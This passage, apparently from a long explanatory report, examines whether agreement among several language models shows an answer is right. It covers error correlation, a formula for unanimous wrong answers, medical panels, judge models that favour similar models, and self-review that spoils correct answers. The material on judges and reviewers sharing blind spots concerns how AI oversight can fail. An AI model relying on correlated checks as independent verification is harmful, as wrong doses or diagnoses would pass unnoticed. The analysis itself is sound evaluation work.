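Part of the panel's advantage may come from stronger members rather than from different mistakes. Leaving Qwen or DeepSeek out of the four-model panel raised its AIME 2024 score from 70% to about 77%. To control for this, Liu compared panels with repeated samples at the same average accuracy per member. The panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA they scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.6 points higher. The clearest evidence that different mistakes cause the gain therefore comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 mathematics problems.

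The error correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same questions, does point the same way. It runs from 0, where one model's failure has no bearing on another's, to 1, where all fail on exactly the same questions. Averaged over five of the sets, it was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers, which were still far from independent. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* put 31 expert statements to 11 models but did not count the models as 11 independent samples, because some shared a model family or training data.

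A panel of models that gives better answers isn't always better at showing which of them are right. In the equal-accuracy comparison on AIME 2024, agreement among one model's samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement across the panel did.

### How likely is a unanimous wrong answer?

Liu also derives a formula for the chance that every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. The formula uses the models' average accuracy *a*, their error correlation *ρ*, the number of models *M*, and a shared-misconception rate *s*. The rate *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the wrong answer that other wrong models tend to give.

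The derivation starts from the idea that some questions are harder than others for every model. Let *p* be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. Once *p* is fixed, the models fail independently, so all of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. Across questions, *p* varies around the average *a*. If it varies a lot, most failures fall on the same hard questions, and the error correlation is high. Liu describes the variation with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose spread is set by *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*M* over that curve gives the chance that all the models are wrong:

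P(all wrong) = [(1 − *a*)*k* / *k*] × [((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) / (*k* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) / (*k* + *M* − 1)]

Each wrong model gives the common wrong answer with probability *s*, so all *M* of them do so with probability *s*^*M*. Therefore:

P(all give the same wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × P(all wrong)

If three models each have an accuracy of 0.9, with an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.6, then *k* is 2.33. The first model is wrong 10% of the time. When it is, the second is wrong 37% of the time, and when both are, the third is wrong 51.5% of the time. The product of these three factors is 1.9%, the share of questions that all three models get wrong. Multiplying that by 0.6³, or 0.216, gives 0.41%, the share on which all three give the same wrong answer.

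The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.93 × 0.946 = 79.2%, using the same product with *a* in place of 1 − *a*. Unanimous answers therefore make up 79.6% of the total, and about 0.5% of them are wrong (0.41 out of 79.6). With no correlation, only 0.03% of them would be wrong, so a modest correlation makes a unanimous answer about 17 times as likely to be wrong. It also lowers the majority's accuracy from 97.2% to 92.7%, which is not much better than one model's 90%.

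Suppose a hospital uses one of these models and accepts its answer only if the other two agree. In 1,000 answers, the check flags 96 of the 100 wrong ones and 108 of the 900 right ones. In the terms of the first section, its detection rate is 96% and its false-alarm rate is 12%. That would be a very good check, but a person would have to review the 204 flagged answers.

The result is sensitive to both the correlation and the shared-misconception rate. This table keeps three models at 90% accuracy and applies the formula to the correlations that Liu measured as well as to the example:

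| Error correlation | All three right | All three wrong | Wrong among unanimous answers, *s* = 0.6 | Wrong among unanimous answers, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 (the example) | 79.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.47 (different developers) | 82.2% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.68 (one model resampled) | 85.5% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The last column applies to yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer. If a doctor asks whether a dose is safe, three wrong models will always agree, but they may give three different figures if the doctor asks for the maximum dose in milligrams. Asking for the figure should therefore make agreement stronger evidence, provided the models are about as accurate on both questions.

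The formula matched Liu's results fairly well. A version that allows for several common wrong answers was off by an average of 0.9 percentage points in predicting the rate of unanimous errors. The simpler version above did much worse on MMLU-Pro, where it predicted that all four models would share a wrong answer on 41% of questions, compared with an actual figure of 14%. Both versions assume that models fail independently once difficulty is accounted for, so they don't account for questions that look easy but on which every model has learned the same outdated rule. An organisation would also have to measure the formula's inputs on its own questions, and Liu estimates that a few hundred with known answers are enough.

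### Unanimity on mathematics and science

On MATH-500, all four models in Liu's panel agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. On GPQA, they agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those 26 answers were marked wrong. Liu divides the six by all 198 questions and reports a shared-error rate of 3%, but for someone who relies on the unanimous answers, the error rate is 23%.

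Liu examined the six cases and found that in two of them the models' answer was correct but formatted differently from the key, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". Without those two, the residual error is about 15%. In a third case, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram.

These cases may help explain why the GPQA scores look so low. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should get about 25%, yet the panel's selections scored only 35.9%. Liu gives no reason. Liu describes the grading as matching letters, but the prompt in the appendix has no place for answer options, and the GPQA answers quoted there are free text. The models may have answered without seeing the options, while a program compared their wording with the key. If so, the program would have marked some right answers wrong, four correct answers would have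 looked like a shared error, and we can learn little from the GPQA results about how reliable a panel is on science questions.

### Panels in medicine

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They gave 2,133 written cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses. For each case, they combined the models' lists into one panel list, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to models that had done better on a separate portion of the cases.

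The panel's top five diagnoses included the right one more often than any single model's did. This held in each of the five most common specialties. The panel's first diagnosis was right more often than those of four of the models, and about as often as the best model's. A panel was therefore more useful for reminding a doctor of possibilities than for choosing one diagnosis. The gain was larger when the researchers added physicians to the panel, because physicians and models together made more varied mistakes than models alone.

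Exam results are similar. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* asked five models 203 questions five times each. The most common of the 25 answers to each question was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the best model, ChatGPT-o1. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, tested three small models on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and the majority vote scored about 3.5 points below the strongest model. A program trained on past questions to decide which answer to trust scored 4.6 points above the strongest model, but its training required answers already marked right or wrong.

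A hospital that knows which model is best for its work may gain little accuracy from a vote among models. A vote is more useful when the hospital doesn't know, because it protects against having picked a poor model.

Extracting data from records suits a panel better, because each model reads the same document and only has to report what is there. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* (Poser, Klimas and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filled in 18 items, such as the date of diagnosis and current drugs, from 30 reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. The panel kept a value if at least two of the three models gave it. The paper's counts for each item add up to 36 differences from the reference for the panel, compared with 52 to 60 for the individual models. After the researchers set aside harmless differences, the panel's error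 rate was 1.48%, close to the roughly 2% for neurologists.

Two features of the design favor the panel. When no two models agreed, the researchers left the value out and didn't count it as an error, although in practice someone would have to fill it in. They also refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, so the error rate on new reports may be higher.

### Tracing a figure of 95.6%

*The Six Sigma Agent* also cites a panel that raised precision, the share of approved items that are right, from 73.1% to 95.6% on "78 complex cases". The figure comes from *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024). The cases were practice questions for India's civil service exam, on subjects such as the Cabinet Secretariat and reserved seats on local councils, although the paper presents the method as a step towards using models in healthcare, law and finance.

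Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 78 questions and their answers, and experts judged 57 to be correct. Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, then answered each question independently, and the system approved a question only if all three chose the same option. It approved 45, of which 43 were correct.

Naik's table of outcomes appears to swap two of the counts. It lists 19 correct questions and 14 faulty ones as rejected, but only the reverse adds up to 57 correct questions and fits the paper's F1 score. With the counts reversed, the panel caught 19 of 21 faulty questions, a detection rate of 90%, and rejected 14 of 57 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

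The residual error was 4.4% with three models (95% confidence interval about 1% to 15%) and 6.1% with two, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging for multiple-choice questions of this kind, but a supplier can't use it to claim 95.6% reliability for drug doses or legal advice.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Naik used multiple choice partly because longer answers vary too much to compare. In ordinary use, one model may write "1 g daily", another "500 mg twice a day" and a third "no more than 1,000 mg". All three give the same total, but a program comparing the text would count them as three different answers.

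The simplest remedy is to specify the format in the prompt. Kallem had every model end with a line containing only its final answer. A program then extracted that line, removed commas and units from numbers, and compared the results. This works if the prompt specifies the unit. Otherwise, the program would treat "1 g" and "1,000 mg" as different answers because it compares 1 with 1,000, and it could count "5 mg" and "5 g" as a match.

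Comparing answers that are names requires a dictionary, because models can word the same answer differently. Zöller and colleagues mapped every diagnosis to SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms in which synonyms share one code. They first standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an entry with exactly the same words. This worked for 78% of the models' diagnoses. For the rest, they compared embeddings and took the closest entry. Across all the prompts they tried, the mapping reduced 53,454 different wordings to 14,251 medical concepts.

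When the team ran the embedding method on diagnoses that already had an exact match, it gave the same code as exact matching 99.4% of the time. Those diagnoses had easier wordings, so the embedding method may make more mistakes on diagnoses without an exact match.

Embeddings are riskier for doses. "The maximum is 1,000 mg a day" and "The maximum is 2,000 mg a day" differ by one digit and are likely to have very similar embeddings, so a program should extract and compare numbers, units and words such as "not" separately. Stricter matching catches more real disagreements and lets fewer errors through, but it also sends more correct answers to a person.

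Some answers are better compared by what they do than by how they are written. Liu asked four models to write short programs, ran the programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if all the outputs matched. When the programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed. A bank could test spreadsheet formulas for loan repayments the same way.

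Other answers can't be reduced to a comparable form. Poser and colleagues dropped one item, the patient's current neurological symptoms, because the wording varied too much to evaluate. A legal opinion or a discharge summary has the same problem, unless someone first splits it into separate claims.

### Using disagreement for escalation

When two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. This is true even if their errors are correlated, whereas the case for trusting agreement depends on all three premises. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so the next step is to check a source or ask a person.

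*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having GPT-4 and Claude 3 each diagnose a case, with an expert taking over when they disagree. When the two models agreed, they were right 91.3% of the time on a dataset that combined several kinds of data and 77.6% of the time on one with a single kind. More than one in five agreed diagnoses on the second dataset were therefore wrong, although the paper calls agreement a "robust validation signal".

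Escalation also has to reduce errors enough to justify the work. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro took a 321-question test based on the American medical licensing exam. They agreed on 257 questions and were right on 94.9% of those, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the whole test. A hospital that escalated this pair's disagreements would send about one question in five to a person, without good evidence that the remaining answers were more reliable than DeepSeek-R1's alone.

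A cheaper design runs two models first and adds others only if those two disagree. In Liu's test, this was as accurate as running all four models every time. Only 11% of the MATH-500 problems needed the extra models, compared with 70% of the GPQA questions, so the design saves the most on routine work. Someone still has to review a sample of the answers on which the first two models agree, because those answers get no further check.

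*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the probability that a second model assigns to each token of the first model's answer, instead of matching answers. If the first model has written 2,000 mg and the second assigns "2,000" a very low probability, the system can escalate the answer. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this method flagged errors better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty. But if both models have learned the same wrong dose, the second will assign it a high probability and the answer will pass.

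## How often models share the same wrong answer

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than they would by chance. In the largest study, this happened 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. Pairs of models from different developers shared wrong answers only slightly less often than pairs from the same developer.

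### Counting shared errors

A shared error occurs when two or more models give the same wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they picked the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 100 wrong. They both fail on 40 questions and pick the same wrong option on 24 of those, so the rate of shared wrong answers is 24/40, or 60%. A hospital that accepts an answer whenever the two models match would accept 840 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 2.8% of accepted answers would be wrong (the residual error). If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have picked the same one on about 13 of the 40 questions, and the residual error would be 1.6%. If they had also failed independently, they would both have been wrong on only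 10 questions, and the residual error would be 0.4%. The residual error therefore depends on how often the models fail together, which the error correlation describes, and how often they then pick the same wrong option.

Plain agreement, the share of all questions on which the models give the same answer, is a poor measure of either, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. In this example it is 86.4%, but nearly all of that comes from questions that both models got right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with unrelated errors will agree on at least 81% of questions if both are 90% accurate, and on at least 25% if both are 50% accurate.

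The rate also needs a chance baseline. If a question has *k* options and two wrong models each pick a wrong option at random, they match with probability 1/(*k* − 1). That is 33% for four options and 11% for ten.

This baseline assumes that wrong models choose each wrong option equally often, which is rarely true. If a question about the metformin patient with a limit of 1,000 mg offers 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 mg, a wrong model will probably choose 2,000 mg, because that is the limit for the next band. Suppose 70% of wrong models choose it and 15% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then match 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). A rate well above 33% therefore doesn't show that the models have anything in common beyond a tendency to choose the same plausible option, though the danger to the patient is the same whatever the cause.

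### Three hundred and forty-nine models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public leaderboards that publish every model's answers. (They are not the team that tested hallucinations in medicine.) One leaderboard belongs to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other is Stanford's Helm.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
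|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong option when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

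The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. A model's architecture is the design of its network. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. On Helm, two more accurate models from different developers would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, so higher accuracy made far more difference than a shared developer did.

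Some pairs of models gave almost identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 of the Helm questions (about 22%), and picked the same wrong option on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. An organisation that had put both on a panel would have gained almost no independent check from the second model.

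In the third test, 20 models rated the fit between 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies, with no clear difference for models from the same company. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person rates a CV too low, every model that rates it correctly appears to err in the same direction.

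*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. It has a similar weakness, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, even if they worked from different information. The human figures may also come from a different kind of forecast.

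Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, but a good candidate whom one model underrated had little chance of a better rating from another.

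### When one model's answers stand in for the truth

Organisations often lack an answer key for their own questions, so they may use a strong model's answers as the key and score other models against them. Shared errors distort the result, because a wrong answer counts as correct whenever the judge model made the same mistake:

measured accuracy = share both got right + share on which both gave the same wrong answer

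Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and the model under test on 600. Both are right on 560 and both are wrong on 160. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 160, the model gets credit for 560 + 96 = 656 answers, so its measured accuracy is 65.6% instead of 60%.

If the weaker model is the judge instead, the number of matches is still 656, but the model under test now has a true accuracy of 80%, so the test understates its accuracy by more than 14 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using questions with known answers to correct the error rates for each pair of judge and model.

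Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Across all nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained, even when they came from a different family, so using a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

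To measure that resemblance, Goel and colleagues developed a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂, would reach on questions with *k* options:

chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of a set of four-option questions. If both are right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is 0.46. If both are right half the time, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.85.

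The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options instead of its single answer. Two models that split 51 to 49 between the same two options, in opposite directions, then count as nearly alike, although their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues also report that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, which agrees with the result from Kim and colleagues. However, CAPA also counts matching right answers, so two models that both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong can score above 0 even if their wrong answers all differ.

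### What newer models do

The models in both studies are now old. They include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, from GPT-4o mini to versions of GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times. The rate of shared failure varied widely between pairs of models. On one set, GPQA Diamond (a selection of the GPQA science questions), four example pairs chosen to span the range had rates from 2.1% to 46.5%.

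These rates look lower than those from Kim and colleagues partly because Tieman and Markou divide by the cases in which at least one model was wrong. In the opening example, two models each made 100 errors, failed together on 40 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 24. That is 60% of the questions both models got wrong (24 out of 40), but 15% of the questions at least one got wrong (24 out of 160). Published rates are not directly comparable unless they use the same denominator.

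Their chance baseline is also stricter. For each pair, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong option. On average, pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicts, so the popularity of some wrong options doesn't explain all of the overlap.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses the same measure as Kim and colleagues in a smaller test, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. The baseline accounts for how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong.

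| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Rate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The last of these differences could be due to chance, and Ding describes the comparison as exploratory. The rates are close to the 60% on Helm, even though these models came from two competing companies. When a model answered one of these questions again, it usually repeated its wrong answer.

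### Three models on maths lessons

In much professional work, someone reads a messy record and decides what it shows, which is unlike answering questions with fixed options. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models on a task of that kind, though not in a regulated setting. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 extracts from online maths lessons and labelled each with the reason the pupil had gone wrong. They could choose from five reasons, including a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (the right method carried out wrongly), or use a sixth label for extracts that didn't contain enough information.

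The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as CAPA but calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters have only two labels, and each uses "conceptual gap" for 80% of the extracts. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, meaning they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

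Agreement was higher among the three models (pairwise kappa of 0.755 to 0.781) than between each model and the human reference (0.524 to 0.597). A majority vote among the three reached a kappa of 0.568 with the reference, below the best single model. A newer Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting reached 0.594, so a stronger model didn't close the gap.

Part of the gap may come from mistakes in the reference labels. Two researchers labelled the extracts separately, with a kappa of just 0.588, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. Mistakes in the reference labels lower every model's agreement with them but don't affect agreement between the models.

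But whatever the correct label was, the models' most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap". They used the "not enough information" label for 9% to 10% of the extracts, while the researchers used it for 21%. In one extract, a pupil got two steps of a division right before the recording became unclear, so the final answer was missing. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap, and an auditor who saw only their matching labels would have had no reason to doubt them.

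The sample included extra cases that were hard to tell apart, so the size of the gap may not apply to ordinary lessons. But a hospital that has three models classify incident reports could face the same problem, and comparing the models' answers wouldn't reveal it.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a widespread mistake can end up in many models. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, which is consistent with this explanation. However, none of these studies traced a shared error to a shared document or trained models on different texts to see whether they shared fewer errors.

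**Models built from other models.** Many of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of the same few base models. On Helm, when one of Meta's Llama models and the version that can also read images both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. How much overlap comes from one company training a model on another's outputs is less clear. Such training might explain the overlap in a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

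Something about the wording of an answer option can lead a model to choose it, whatever the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), GPT-4o answered nine reading questions 1,200 times each without the passage it needed. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, even though the order of the options varied. On at least one of those three, it still favoured that answer when the prompt also left out the question.

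Models sometimes make the same error because they prefer certain answer letters, but this is probably a minor cause of shared errors in panels of strong models. When Ding moved the answers to 48 GPQA Diamond questions between letters, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found a preference for certain letters across 24 models, but traced most of the effect to one very small model.

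**Shared instructions.** Within a single model, Ali found no sign that errors on different questions were linked when the answers were drawn independently. Errors were linked when the questions shared worked examples in the prompt or a random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Cohn and colleagues gave all three models the same codebook and 17 worked examples, which may be partly why the models leaned the same way. If every model on a panel gets the same badly worded prompt, choosing different models will not remove that source of error.

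Bradley also examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions and is probably the set behind the Hugging Face results. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of these cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional. On the 160 questions that all 37 models failed, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about a quarter to all.

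Errors in the answer keys could still explain some of the link between accuracy and shared error. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions. If a model has 300 answers marked wrong, at most 7% of them are due to the key. If it has only 40, up to half of them could be. Two very accurate models would then often be marked wrong for choosing the same correct option. The studies by Kim and by Goel don't show how much of the trend this accounts for, so neither proves that better models share more real mistakes.

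### What a mix of developers buys

Using models from several developers avoids the worst overlaps, such as those between two versions of one model, but otherwise the benefit is modest. If two models on Helm both get the same 50 questions wrong, the regression implies that they give the same wrong answer on about 31 of them if they come from the same company and 30 if they don't. Models from different companies may also fail on the same questions less often, which this measure doesn't capture. But in Liu's test, the error correlation was only slightly lower between developers than between Qwen models of different sizes.

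*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no benefit from combining judge models from different leading developers on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one reduced it to 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, and the most independent panel didn't always have the most accurate majority vote. On a second test, about safety, the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, so how much a weaker judge hurts a panel's accuracy depends on the task.

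Adding more models doesn't help with questions that they all get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models, and all of them missed the same 16 of 480 mixed questions and the same 6 of 200 from MMLU-Pro, about 3% in each case. This was far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, and the gap remained when only one model per company was included. Voting can't produce the right answer to such a question, but the models' wrong answers may differ, and that disagreement can trigger an escalation.

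Tieman and Markou propose choosing a panel of models by how they write instead of who makes them. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies in pairs, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they removed the effect of each text's mix of characters, the most similar pairs of models had a chance-corrected rate of shared failure of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. When they measured similarity by the meaning of the replies instead, the rates were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. The method needs no answer key, but they haven't yet tested whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer errors.

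An organisation with an answer key can measure shared errors on its own questions, but accurate models make few errors to study. On 300 questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time might both be wrong on 12 and give the same wrong answer on 7 of those. The rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 85%, which is too wide to rank one pair of models above another. Harder questions would produce more joint failures for the same effort. The organisation should also read every question on which the models agree with one another but not with the key, because the key may be wrong.

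Varying the prompt is another easy precaution. Each model on the panel can get the options in a different order, or a differently worded question without options. Asking the models for their reasons is less useful. Bolla and colleagues found that even one model cites different reasons for the same answer from run to run, so different reasons don't show that the models reached the answer independently. If all the models learned the dose limit for metformin from texts written before the 2016 review, a new prompt or another developer's model is unlikely to expose the mistake, but checking the current product information will.

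## Having one model review or debate another

A model that reviews an answer can catch a mistake, but it can also make a right answer wrong. When older models reviewed their own reasoning without new information, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Debate between models usually beats a single answer, but taking the most common answer from the same number of responses has generally worked as well or better.

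### How a reviewer differs from a panel member

Unlike a panel member, a reviewer is given the first answer along with the question, and that answer can influence its own. Suppose a model's answer to the doctor is that the metformin patient with a GFR of 38 can take 2,000 mg a day because the reduction in kidney function is "moderate". A second model given only the question might answer 1,000 mg. If the doctor shows it the first answer and asks whether it is right, the second model may accept the explanation. A professor's supposed opinion had a similar effect in Young's hint test.

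A reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models that answered separately. An organisation can get both kinds of evidence by having the second model answer the question first, saving that answer, and only then asking it to review the other model's answer.

Review takes three main forms:

- **Self-review:** A model answers. The user asks it to look for problems in its answer, and it then answers again with its own criticism in view.
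- **A judge model:** One model answers. Another reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict, a score or a list of faults. The organisation then accepts the answer, escalates it or sends it back for revision.
- **Debate:** Several models answer independently. Each reads the others' answers and keeps or changes its own. After one or more such rounds, a program takes the majority answer.

Vera, a Dutch service, has GPT and Grok check Claude's draft and Perplexity run a web search. If Claude drafts 2,000 mg and the other models have learned the same wrong limit, GPT and Grok may both approve it. According to IO+, outside information enters only at the end, through Perplexity's search. Users can see which facts the models challenged and how they settled each dispute, but the article doesn't explain what rule they follow. A buyer should treat the maker's claims as untested.

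### When a review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the review turns wrong, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a second model reviews the answers. If the reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, it fixes 30 and ruins 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The review raises accuracy only if the percentage of wrong answers corrected, divided by the percentage of right answers spoiled, is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the first model's accuracy. That threshold is 9 when the first model is 90% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate.

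A reviewer that lowers accuracy by rewriting answers may still be useful for choosing which ones to escalate. If the organisation keeps the original answers and escalates the 75 that the reviewer would change, 925 answers pass and 70 of them are wrong. The error rate among those that pass is 7.6%, compared with 10% without the review.

### A model reviewing its own answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review on the leading models of the time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

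In one problem, GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly worked out that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. When prompted to review its answer and find the problems, it replied that a pack of four lasts two days, so Terry needs 15 packs, but then multiplied 15 by the daily cost of $2.50 instead of the pack price of $5. It gave a final answer of $37.50, with an apology for its supposed mistake.

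The same prompt also led GPT-3.5 to correct a real error. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model first subtracted the absent guests twice, which gave nine bags and $18. On review, it subtracted them once and got the right answer, 12 bags and $24. But in its written criticism, it wrongly identified the 0.75 given in the question as the error, so anyone who kept only the criticism would have a wrong account of what was corrected.

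Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct. After two rounds, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. With the same prompt, the accuracy of the weaker Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%, so wording explains only part of the loss in accuracy.

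Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review because they used the answer key to stop the model once it was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question had five options, so after a wrong answer, a model guessing at random among the other four would find the right one within two attempts half the time. That would raise its score to 87.9%, so most of the gain requires no skill at reviewing.

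Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey, set self-correction beside correction with outside feedback:

| Task and model | First answer | After self-correction | With outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
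| Stacking blocks, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |

The outside feedback in the first two rows comes from the answer key, which no hospital has for a new patient. The last two rows are more useful because a program checked the solutions against fixed rules. Self-correction helped with the block-stacking task, so it isn't always harmful.

These results all come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from planted calculation errors, which suggests that current reasoning models may be much better reviewers, although a model probably finds its own mistakes harder to spot than planted ones.

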